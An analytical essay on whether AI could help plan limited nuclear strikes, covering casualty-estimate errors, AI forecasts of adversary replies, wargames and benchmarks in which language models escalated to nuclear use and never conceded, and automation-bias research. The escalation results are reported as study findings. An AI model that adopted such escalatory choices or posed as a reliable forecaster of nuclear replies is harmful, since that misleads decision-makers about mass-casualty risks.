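Nuclear winter is the idea that smoke from a large nuclear war would cause severe global cooling. Frankel and two colleagues wrote in 2015 that a consensus had formed against it, on the grounds that too little soot would reach high altitudes. Two of the three had funded research on both sides of the debate while at the Defense Department. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) describes scientists as divided. The National Academies recommended that US agencies compare the competing models systematically.

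Climate effects probably matter little to the estimate for a strike with one or two weapons, because global cooling would require many large fires. They would matter if the strike led to a wider war, in which enemy retaliation could also kill far more people than the strike itself.

### What staff could calculate in advance

Staff know the weapons and targets of a pre-planned option long before a crisis, so they have time to run even slow models repeatedly. If they tested every combination of eight wind directions, four seasons, day and night populations, and three assumptions about shelter, they would need 192 runs per option, or 19,200 for a hundred options. If each run took an hour, a hundred computers could finish in eight days. During a crisis, an officer could then look up the case closest to the actual conditions.

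A bespoke option with new targets would have no stored results. Developers could run a slow simulation thousands of times and train an AI model to imitate it. The model could then estimate in seconds what the simulation would produce for a case nobody had run. In a regional crisis lasting hours or days, staff might have time to run the full simulation on the leading options to check the model's estimates.

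A model trained on a simulation's results reproduces the simulation's faults, such as leaving out fire. It may also be less accurate than the simulation for cities unlike those used in training. Developers have little real data for correcting these errors. Only two cities have suffered nuclear attack. The United States last tested a weapon in the atmosphere in 1962 and underground in 1992, and only about a tenth of its more than 1,000 tests were for studying weapon effects.

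*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the State Department, lists poor training data among the ways AI could increase nuclear risk. Developers would also need specialists to judge whether a fast model's answers were plausible. Frankel and colleagues warned in 2015 that the United States was losing such specialists as the generation that had worked on nuclear tests retired.

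AI might help more with the inputs to a casualty calculation than with the calculation itself. Fallout tools can already use current weather, so the larger gain would probably come from current population data. Software might use satellite images or mobile phone data to estimate where people had fled. If half a city had moved into villages near an air base, a stored estimate based on the census could be badly wrong even if the physics was perfect. The new population figures could also go out of date.

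### When two estimates overlap

Suppose staff estimate that option A would kill 20,000 people and option B would kill 35,000, and that each figure could be too high or too low by a factor of three. A could then kill about 6,700 to 60,000 people, and B about 11,700 to 105,000. These ranges overlap heavily, but A may still be the safer choice, depending on why the estimates might be wrong.

Suppose a model estimates that option A would kill 20,000 people and option B 35,000. If both estimates contain the same error, the ranking stays the same. For example, if the model ignores fire and fire would double the deaths in each case, the true figures are 40,000 and 70,000. Independent errors could reverse the ranking. Staff might have missed a refugee camp near A's target and counted people near B's target who had already left, so that A would kill 45,000 and B 15,000.

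Suppose, for simplicity, that the factor of three covers 90 percent of cases and that the errors, measured as ratios, follow a bell curve. If the errors were independent, B would turn out to be the less deadly option about 28 percent of the time. If they were almost entirely shared, with a correlation of 0.9, this would fall to about 3 percent.

Leaving the same effect out of two casualty estimates can produce different errors in each. Suppose that, with fire left out, the estimate for option A is lower than the estimate for option B. Most of A's deaths would be in a densely built city, while most of B's would come from fallout over open country. Adding fire might raise A's estimate to 40,000 and leave B's at 35,000, making A's the higher of the two.

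A correct ranking of the options can still lead to a bad decision. A president might refuse to order any strike that would kill more than 50,000 people. On the original estimates, both options fall within that limit. If the true figures are twice as high, only A does, and if they are three times as high, neither does. A president comparing a nuclear strike with a conventional one, or with waiting, also needs the estimates to be roughly accurate.

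Fast software could help by running thousands of paired simulations of the two options, with the same winds and assumptions about fire within each pair. It could then report that option A killed fewer people in, say, 80 percent of the pairs. This would be more informative than two overlapping ranges of estimated deaths, although the percentage would reflect only the sources of error the designers had included.

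### Whether precise figures make a strike easier to order

Precise estimates could make a strike look more acceptable to a president than it is, because a figure of 6,400 deaths implies more control over the outcome than anyone has. Frankel and colleagues say that a nuclear weapon with no fallout and less blast would be "inherently more usable". A low casualty estimate, even a wrong one, might also make an existing weapon seem more usable.

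Software that searches many options for the lowest death toll adds to this danger, because the more options it compares, the more likely it is to pick one whose deaths it has underestimated. Suppose it produces 100 options, each of which would actually kill 30,000 people, and the estimates have independent errors of the size used above. The lowest estimate would typically be about 6,000, and that option would go to the top of the list although it was no less deadly than the others. With only five options, the lowest estimate would typically be about 14,000.

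Without an estimate of casualties and damage, a president would still have to choose, but would know less about the harm. Chambers and colleagues note that a short decision window leaves less time to assess the benefits and risks of each course of action. Advisers might call a strike "limited" when it would kill tens of thousands of people, and even a rough estimate, if produced quickly, could expose that mistake before the president gave the order.

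There is some evidence that knowing the consequences makes officials more cautious. Eisenhower said that Kistiakowsky's 1960 briefing on the war plan "frightened the devil out of me", and he wondered whether the plan should call for only one attack on each target instead of many. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2023), a Washington group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, describes a similar expectation in the debate over nuclear winter. Some members of the US defence community worried that wider understanding of the effects would make threats of nuclear use less credible. Others thought that such terrible consequences were a reason to strengthen deterrence.

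But these reactions were to huge attacks and possible global catastrophe, so they provide little evidence of how a president would respond to an estimate of 6,000 deaths. The objection is more convincing for estimates of that size. Staff could reduce the danger by stating what the number leaves out. An estimate of "at least 20,000 deaths from blast, with fire and fallout not counted" is harder to mistake for the full death toll of a strike than "20,000 deaths".

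## Whether AI can forecast how an adversary would respond

A strike that kills few people can still be the worst choice if the enemy answers it with a much larger one. Suppose option A would kill 5,000 people, option B would kill 30,000, and a large enemy reply to either would kill a million. Option A kills 25,000 fewer people at first, but its expected death toll is higher if it is more than 2.5 percentage points more likely than B to provoke that reply. Even with perfect casualty estimates for each strike, a president would need a forecast of the reply to know which option was safer, and a small error in that forecast could reverse the answer.

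*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) uses the term "inadvertent escalation" for an intentional act that crosses an adversary's red line without the attacker knowing it. A good forecast would prevent this mistake.

### What a planner would ask the model

A planner could give a language model the role of the enemy leadership, describe the crisis and a proposed strike, and ask how it would respond. Repeating this for each option would produce likely responses that the planner could use to rank the options. The Heritage Foundation (2026) used a similar method to compare nuclear postures. Its researchers gave GPT-5.1 an identity, a mandate and material from a tabletop exercise, then ran each scenario 100 times. Each run varied assumptions such as alliance unity, regime stability and appetite for risk.

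If ten of 100 runs ended in a nuclear reply, the 10 percent figure would measure the model's outputs, though a planner might report it as the chance of a nuclear reply. The figure also depends on which assumptions the planners varied and how widely. With only 100 runs, random variation alone could put it anywhere from about 5 to 17 percent. A computer could manage about 2,500 runs of each option, which would usually reveal a 2.5-point gap between options, but the extra runs would only measure more precisely how often the model produces a nuclear reply. If the model is wrong about the enemy, the error will probably appear in most of the 2,500 runs.

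A model can also play the enemy over several moves, so that planners see a simulated response to each of their own moves. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) calls this an "AI-powered adversary", meaning a system that simulates a state's decisions from that state's objectives, institutions and thresholds for escalation. The institute ran an AI-enabled wargame with NATO defence attachés in November 2025.

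### No record to learn from

A model could learn from histories, military doctrine, leaders' speeches, old wargames and intelligence reports. Scholars have also coded nearly 500 international crises as data for computers. But none of these sources can show how a nuclear-armed enemy actually responded to a limited nuclear strike, which is what a president would most want to know, because no nuclear-armed country has ever been attacked with nuclear weapons. When the United States used them against Japan in 1945, Japan had none.

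Horowitz and colleagues point out that rule-based software often performs poorly in novel situations because it can only follow the rules people have given it. Newer systems learn from examples, but there are no examples of a nuclear exchange. An enemy who knew Washington used a forecasting model would also have a reason to feed it false data.

The available evidence could bias a model towards predicting either restraint or escalation. Every crisis between nuclear powers so far has ended without nuclear use, so a model that always predicted "no nuclear reply" would have a perfect record. But the strategic literature is full of arguments for nuclear threats and limited strikes, and Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie think this writing skews language models towards escalation. There has been no nuclear exchange to show which tendency is more accurate.

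Better intelligence would only partly help AI forecast an adversary's response. Satellites can show missile launchers leaving their garages, but the enemy leader may not decide what to do until the United States acts, and may then mistake a small strike for the start of a large one. Vaddi's point that nuclear use is a political judgment applies to the enemy leader as much as to the president.

Human experts have no record of nuclear exchanges to learn from either, so the missing data is a reason to distrust a precise probability from anyone. But the experts may have met the adversary's leader, or at least share some of that leader's fears.

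### Payne's simulated crises

The most detailed public evidence on language models in nuclear crises comes from a set of games in which the models played each other. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

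On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They picked their actions from 30 options described in words, to which Payne had attached hidden numbers:

- eight ways of giving ground, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender (-5 to -95)
- a return to pre-crisis positions (0)
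- eleven steps from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war (3 to 100)
- four nuclear steps short of an attack, including a test explosion and a threat against the enemy's forces (125 to 350)
- a limited strike on a military target (450), an attack on a homeland base (575) and multiple battlefield strikes (725)
- a threat to destroy cities (850) and a final warning (950)
- a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres (1000)

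To simulate accidents, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced knew that the escalation was unintended.

The table shows the share of games in which each model reached at least a given step. The shares count both sides of the game each model played against itself.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125) | Limited strike (450) | Threat to cities (850) | All-out nuclear war (1000) |
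|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a lower step and the accident rule raised that choice to all-out war. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, focuses on this rule.

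Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. In the nine games with no deadline other than a 40-turn limit, GPT-5.2 reached 450 or higher on one of the six sides it played. In the twelve games with deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, it did so on all eight. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one, while Claude won all six without a deadline and two of six with one.

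Payne admits that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. In another, they were told that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was the destruction of the nation. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to those instructions as much as to the deadline.

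The scoring also favoured escalation. The side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two steps, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat to destroy cities had its full effect on territory only after one side had used nuclear weapons, which gave both players a reason to use them. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the published rules include no penalty for civilian deaths. The results of earlier turns could reasonably lead a model to treat restraint as a losing strategy.

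### What the 95 percent counts

The press has widely repeated the study's 95 percent figure. Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* reports that the models "decided to deploy nuclear weapons in 95% of the scenarios". Some of the confusion about what the figure measures comes from the paper, which gives 95 percent as both the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling and the share that saw "tactical nuclear use".

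Both figures can be correct, because 95 percent of 21 games is about 20. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond signalling. Each model's rates are compatible with at least one side reaching 450 in all the other games.

The 95 percent figure for nuclear use counts every game in which either side reached 450 or higher at least once. It is not the share of decisions in which the models chose a nuclear strike, or the share of each model's games in which it used one. The rates in the table imply that 32 of the 42 sides, or 76 percent, reached 450. This may explain why Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75 percent.

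The word "use" is also slightly too strong, because the count includes threats to destroy cities and final warnings, which rank above a limited strike on the scale but involve no explosion. Payne mentions three strategic threats that came before any nuclear use. If these occurred in three different games and no strike followed in any of them, 17 of the 21 games, or 81 percent, would have had an actual strike. That would still be a very high share, but it comes from three models playing under one set of rules.

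### How well the models predicted each other

A decision aid would predict an adversary's moves, so the models' predictions in Payne's games are more relevant to a president than their nuclear strikes. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.2 and 51 percent for Gemini.

The uneven scale makes these results look better than they are. Large military exercises score 40 and deep conventional strikes score 90, so a forecast of exercises would count as accurate even if the enemy bombed bases deep inside the country. The same margin is much stricter near the top of the scale, because neighbouring steps there are at least 50 points apart and often more than 100.

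Large underestimates matter most, and Claude's forecast was at least 200 points too low 6 percent of the time, Gemini's 8 percent and GPT-5.2's 11 percent. If the errors were independent, even a 6 percent rate per turn would mean a 63 percent chance of at least one such error in a 16-turn game, which is about the average length. On average, GPT-5.2 predicted too little aggression and Gemini too much, so a planner who consulted both might get quite different forecasts for the same adversary.

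Some of the worst failures came just before a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to victory with two turns left. It interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve and predicted a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy cities and won. In another game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes, which the accident rule then raised to all-out war. Both forecasts relied on GPT-5.2's past restraint when it had the least reason to remain restrained. A real enemy might face a deadline that US intelligence didn't know about.

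Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents mistook the accidents for deliberate moves. A forecast that repeated this mistake would overstate an enemy's aggression.

The models' answers rated confidence as low, medium or high. The study therefore cannot show whether events a model rates as 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time, which a president comparing two options would need to know.

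A simulated enemy that never gives ground may be an even bigger problem for planners. In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options for conceding, not even a symbolic gesture. The least aggressive choice was to return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 percent of all actions. A limited nuclear strike is meant to make the enemy stop, so almost every such strike would look futile against an opponent that never concedes. That result may be a useful warning, or it may be a product of the models and the games' rules.

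### What happens when the question changes

Payne's models acted as leaders rather than advisers, and he says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He also acknowledges that twenty-one games are too few for firm statistics, and the companies have since released newer models. Later work with different rules, and in some cases different models, suggests that the results depend heavily on the exercise's design.

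In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put two AI-run nuclear powers in a border dispute. The models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations, and avoided it again after the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The models started using nuclear weapons only when the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

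League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and changed two features of Payne's design, so they do not claim to know which change mattered. But if the enemy's assigned goal has this much influence, a forecast mostly reflects the planners' assumption about what the enemy wants. Peters's proposed model of Chinese decisions would also need an assumption about what China wants.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test that put models in a role closer to that of an adviser. Eight models recommended a course of action in 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and answered every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, were a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Actual use was rare, and the model that chose it most often, a newer version of Gemini, did so 1.9 percent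 of the time.

This seems to contradict Payne's results, but a game contains many decisions. If each side had a 1.9 percent chance of choosing nuclear use on every turn, and the choices were independent, nuclear use would occur at least once in 46 percent of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap could come from differences in the scoring, the stories or the models.

Jensen and colleagues tested what models recommend to their own side, not what they expect an enemy to do, but the findings on consistency apply to both. The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might reflect real knowledge of North Korea or only its reputation, and the benchmark can't show which because it has no correct answers.

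A model's answer can also depend on the language used. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested models in Japanese as well as English, and Jensen and colleagues report that some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. A planner asking about Chinese leaders might want to compare the answers in English and Chinese. A difference would show that the forecast depends on the language, but not which answer is right.

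Escalation was already a concern with earlier models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes games from 2024 in which language models ran eight simulated countries, choosing from 27 actions over two weeks. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, with no predictable pattern.

No human group has played Payne's games under the same rules, so nobody knows whether people would have done better. The closest evidence in this literature is a 2024 US-China wargame that compared models with national security experts. Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, but that game had no nuclear options.

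People also escalate in wargames. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 US game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn policymakers against the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. League and Dawson warn that games give human players a bias towards action that real crises do not. Comparing models with human players would show whether models play like people, but not whether either group behaves as real leaders would.

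Payne suggests the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If so, a simulated enemy would use nuclear weapons more readily than a real one. He also considers the opposite possibility, that the taboo on nuclear use is weaker than it looks because no crisis has yet tested it hard enough. Both explanations fit the historical record because it contains so little data.

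### Using a model without believing its probabilities

Supporters reasonably reply that planners can learn from a model without trusting its probability estimates. Tired advisers may settle on one or two likely reactions, whereas a model can list twenty in seconds. Staff can then check whether the plan covers each one.

In one of Payne's games, Gemini's written reasoning included the possibility that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might be hiding preparations for a real strategic strike, but its forecast was only another nuclear threat. GPT-5.2's actual move was a final warning, which the game's accident rule turned into an all-out attack. An adviser would have had better warning of the danger from Gemini's reasoning than from its forecast.

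Staff could also use a model to argue the enemy's side. They might ask it for the strongest argument that China or Russia would see a limited strike as the start of a larger attack, and then for the strongest argument that the same country would stop fighting. Officials could do most of this before a crisis, have specialists on the country correct the results, and add them to a handbook like the one Chambers and colleagues proposed.

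A model's list of twenty possible reactions doesn't show which ones deserve attention, and a well-written argument can sound convincing without any evidence. The list may also leave out a whole type of response. If Payne's models are typical, it is likely to omit concessions, so staff should write their own list before they see the model's. In exercises, they could measure the benefit by counting the reactions on the model's list that the staff had missed and specialists considered serious.

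Software can also calculate how much the risk of a large reply would have to differ between two options to change which is better. In the example at the start of this section, it could show the president that option A is better unless it is more than 2.5 percentage points likelier than B to provoke the large reply. This requires no forecast from the model, though it still needs estimates of how many people each strike and the reply would kill. The president and advisers would have to judge whether the difference was likely to be that large. If they could not tell, they would at least know that A's lower casualty figure was not enough reason to choose it.

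### Testing forecasts on smaller crises

Analysts can test a model's forecasts on events well short of nuclear war, such as border clashes, missile tests and seizures of ships. They would ask it questions with clear answers and a time limit, such as whether a country will carry out an air strike on its neighbour within seven days of an attack. They would record the model's probability before anyone knew the outcome.

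One common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10 percent scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. Analysts would also check calibration, which is whether events given a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time.

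A model can be well calibrated without helping anyone tell one crisis from another. If countries retaliate after 10 percent of such incidents, a model that always answers "10 percent" will be perfectly calibrated. A useful model would have to forecast better than that rule, and better than regional specialists who had the same reports and the same amount of time.

The questions should mostly concern future events, because a language model's training data may include how past crises ended. Changing the names of the countries may not disguise a famous case. But waiting for new crises is slow, especially when testing forecasts of unlikely replies. Suppose a model gives certain replies a 2 percent chance and they happen 10 percent of the time. In 100 such forecasts, about ten of these replies would occur instead of the predicted two, and the error would be obvious. In 20 forecasts, none would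 occur about one time in eight. Asking several questions about each crisis would help less than asking the same number about separate crises, because the answers would be related.

In a real crisis, researchers can also observe only how the enemy responded to what the leader did. A model that ranks options must also forecast responses to the rejected ones, and nobody can check those forecasts. Wargames can partly make up for this, because organisers can replay the same crisis with a different opening move. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum built an experimental game, SIGNAL, to measure how certain kinds of nuclear weapon affect the threshold for nuclear use. Researchers could have people and models play a similar game under the same rules, then compare each model's forecasts with what the human players did.

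If a model did badly in tests on smaller crises, a president would have no reason to consult it in a larger one. Even a model that did well might fail once nuclear weapons had been used, because leaders might then behave in ways that no smaller crisis had revealed.

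## How people use machine advice under time pressure

A machine's advice improves a decision only if people accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They can fail to do this in two ways. Automation bias is accepting the advice when other evidence should have led the user to reject it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting the advice when it is better than the user's own judgment.

Most warnings about AI advice concern automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, but rejecting correct advice can also kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and trusted their own mistaken judgment.

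Automation bias can also lead to inaction. An officer might fail to look for a refugee camp near a target because the software has not flagged one. Researchers call this an error of omission, as opposed to an error of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice.

### How one mistake could reach the president

Suppose that during a regional war, software combines several intelligence reports into an assessment that the enemy is moving nuclear warheads to a missile base. The assessment is wrong, but an analyst with little time accepts it. Planners then use another program to generate options and accept its proposal to strike the base, although the strike would do nothing about the launchers that have already left. The STRATCOM commander and the defence secretary read the resulting briefing and both recommend the strike. The president hears that the analyst, the planners and two senior advisers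 agree, but they all relied on the first program's assessment.

When several advisers repeat the same tool's answer, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears to be. Suppose three advisers answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80 percent of the time. If they work independently and all agree, they are right about 98 percent of the time. If all three repeat the answer of a tool that is right 80 percent of the time, that answer is still only 80 percent likely to be right.

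The same applies to catching mistakes. If three people each have an independent 30 percent chance of noticing an error, about a third of errors will get past all of them. If only one of them checks and the others rely on that check, 70 percent will get through.

Aversion to machine advice could cause mistakes at the same points. Software might correctly classify activity at a base as routine, and an analyst might dismiss the result. Planners might ignore a good conventional option because it came from a program, or a president might reject a casualty estimate because it was higher than expected. These mistakes could be harder to find later, because staff seldom pass on advice they have rejected.

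Officers may accept the software's advice to avoid blame. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that officers can blame the software if they follow bad advice, but take the blame themselves if they override it and are wrong. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, add that language models imitate human deliberation so well that leaders may mistake their output for reasoned judgment. Both arguments are plausible, but neither paper measures how often these effects occur.

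### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Some of the best measurements come from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten test rounds, with either ten or seven seconds to answer.

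In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it. The researchers varied three things at random:

- whether they described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether they described it as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still in testing
- whether its advice was right

These made eight combinations, and in a ninth condition participants received no advice.

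People who knew least about AI changed their answer after about 20 percent of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25 percent for people with a middling background in AI and 16 percent for those with the strongest background. People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those who had got every round right. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake.

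Participants also followed AI advice more in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points. This is the closest the experiment comes to measuring time pressure. But those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase was due to the time limit.

### The West Point comparison

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. The director of a compulsory international relations course had invited 529 cadets taking it to participate, offering a tiny bonus towards their grade. The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

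The researchers measured the two errors only in the easier rounds with an AI adviser, because participants in those rounds could check the advice against a picture guide.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as an estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
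| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all rounds analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second row gives the most useful measure of automation bias because it leaves out rounds in which the AI was right. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and trust in AI. The cadets were clearly harder to mislead, with a 95 percent range of 4.4 to 12.1 percent, compared with 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public.

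The third row is much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. But they seem to have counted people who had no reason to switch. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, which gives about 524 rounds with one. They analysed 516, apparently including almost every round with an AI adviser, even those in which a cadet was right, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the answer. True aversion could be much lower than 45 percent.

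The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, had extensive training, and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The public changed theirs in 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The overall rates in the paper's summary tables are about twice as high as those in its text, but the cadets switched less often than the public in both.

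Military training probably helped the cadets, according to the study, but this could not be proven. The cadets all attended one American academy and took the survey three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common. They were also better at the task from the start, with 77 percent correct in practice compared with the public's 52 percent. The statistical adjustment covers practice scores, but not nationality or the year of the survey.

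The task is also very different from a nuclear decision. A cadet could compare the picture with the guide and see that the AI was wrong, but nobody can look up whether a limited strike will end a war. A mistake in the survey also had no consequences. The cadets were about 22 years old, and Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with mid- and late-career officers. The results are most relevant to junior staff checking verifiable facts, such as whether a radar track matches a known aircraft.

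### Accurate tools, explanations and pressure from above

A tool's good record can make people check it less. A 2016 review of research in medicine and other fields, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. If this holds for military staff, a nuclear planning tool that performed well in every exercise might be the one they check least in a real crisis. The exercises would also have given them little practice in noticing its mistakes.

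A common answer to this problem is to have the software explain its reasons, which may help users spot a bad one. But according to other research that Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A president with ten minutes might get one of these, because a short explanation would leave out most of the reasoning and a full one would take too long to read. This research did not test presidents or nuclear choices, so it is a reason to test explanations rather than to leave them out.

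The war in Gaza is the best-known case of people reviewing AI recommendations in a hurry. Amoroso and colleagues rely on reports by the magazines +972 and Local Call, whose anonymous sources worked with Israeli targeting software. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each proposed target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Another said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

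These accounts are disputed. Kahn and colleagues say the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the software's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. On either account, commanders strongly influenced how carefully people used the software. A president would not have a quota of targets to approve, but the staff preparing options could face similar pressure if their superiors judged them by speed.

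### The present menu also steers the choice

A president choosing from pre-planned options without AI would also be subject to outside influence. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute studied this with a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit. Each participant plays a US president who learns of an incoming missile attack and has about 15 minutes to decide whether to launch US land-based missiles before they are destroyed.

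Borger (2021), in *’15 minutes to save the world’*, described sitting at a virtual desk with three options on sheets of paper while people shouted at him through an earpiece and from screens. The most moderate option would have killed at least five million people and the largest up to 45 million. IFSH, Kütt's institute, gives the same range in *15 Minutes to Save the World*.

Weiner and Kütt collected their data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Their abstract for a seminar there, which the program published, describes one experiment and two controlled observations. They conclude that the results cast doubt on whether any president would make the rational assessment that US nuclear policy expects. The abstract does not give the number of participants who chose each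 option. The data they deposited in a public archive (Weiner and Kütt 2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*) are transcripts of the sessions and of interviews afterwards.

The available figures are second-hand. In notes to an interview with Weiner, Riles reports that two-thirds of participants launch. Kütt told Borger in 2021 that very few people had chosen not to respond. The two statements may describe different groups of participants, and neither is precise enough to predict what a president would do. The simulation also had no AI adviser, so it is evidence only about the existing process, to which AI would be added.

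Survey experiments are less realistic but much larger. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, gave 2,957 American adults a fictional news article about a ground war with Iran that the United States would eventually win. Participants could continue the war or use a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to end it sooner. In most versions the strike would save all the American troops expected to die, a number that ranged from 100 to 40,000. Some participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and others read two million.

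Later in the survey, everyone chose again from a list of both strikes and the ground war, and support for the smaller strike rose. According to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, many people who had rejected a nuclear strike when it was the only alternative to the ground war accepted the smaller strike, the "better bomb," when a worse one was also listed. Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect. Daniel Post, a co-author and former nuclear strike adviser at STRATCOM, said that simply listing different options can increase the chance of nuclear use.

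People's emotional response can also weaken as a death toll grows, which Slovic calls "psychic numbing." In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, which used the same basic story, about 56 percent of people approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. Approval was only eight percentage points lower, at 48 percent, for a strike that would kill two million.

How staff present the number of lives saved also matters. Slovic and colleagues found less support for a strike that cut expected American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than for one that cut them from 8,000 to zero, although both would save 8,000 people. Even if all its figures were correct, a decision aid could therefore influence a president by showing either the deaths prevented or the deaths remaining.

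The participants were ordinary adults answering online, without a president's briefings or responsibility, so the experiments are better evidence that presentation matters than of how much it would matter in the White House. They still weaken the assumption that a short paper menu, unlike software, is neutral. They also suggest a danger in software that produces many options, because a strike that kills 5,000 people may look restrained on a list where the other nine strikes kill more.

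None of these experiments gave machine advice to someone making a nuclear decision against a deadline. The aircraft studies involved machine advice and a deadline, while the simulation and the surveys involved a nuclear choice. An experiment that added an AI adviser to The Nuclear Biscuit, and randomly varied whether its advice was right or wrong, would come much closer to that situation.

### When a good tool makes a team worse

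A simple formula shows how the two errors combine:

**Team error = t(1 − c) + (1 − t)r**

Here, t is the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, c is the share of its errors that people catch, and r is the share of its correct advice that they wrongly reject. The first part of the formula measures automation bias, and the second measures algorithm aversion.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the tool is wrong in 10 percent of familiar crises, and that people catch 30 percent of its errors and reject 5 percent of its correct advice. Automation bias then leads to wrong decisions in 7 percent of these crises (0.10 × 0.70) and aversion to the tool in another 4.5 percent (0.90 × 0.05), so the team is wrong 11.5 percent of the time. If the same people would be wrong 20 percent of the time without the tool, the tool is a clear improvement.

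If an unfamiliar crisis raises the tool's error rate to 40 percent and people treat its advice as before, the team's error rate is 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.31, or 31 percent. If unaided people are still wrong only 20 percent of the time, the tool has made the team considerably worse. With these values of c and r, the tool helps only if its own error rate is below about 23 percent.

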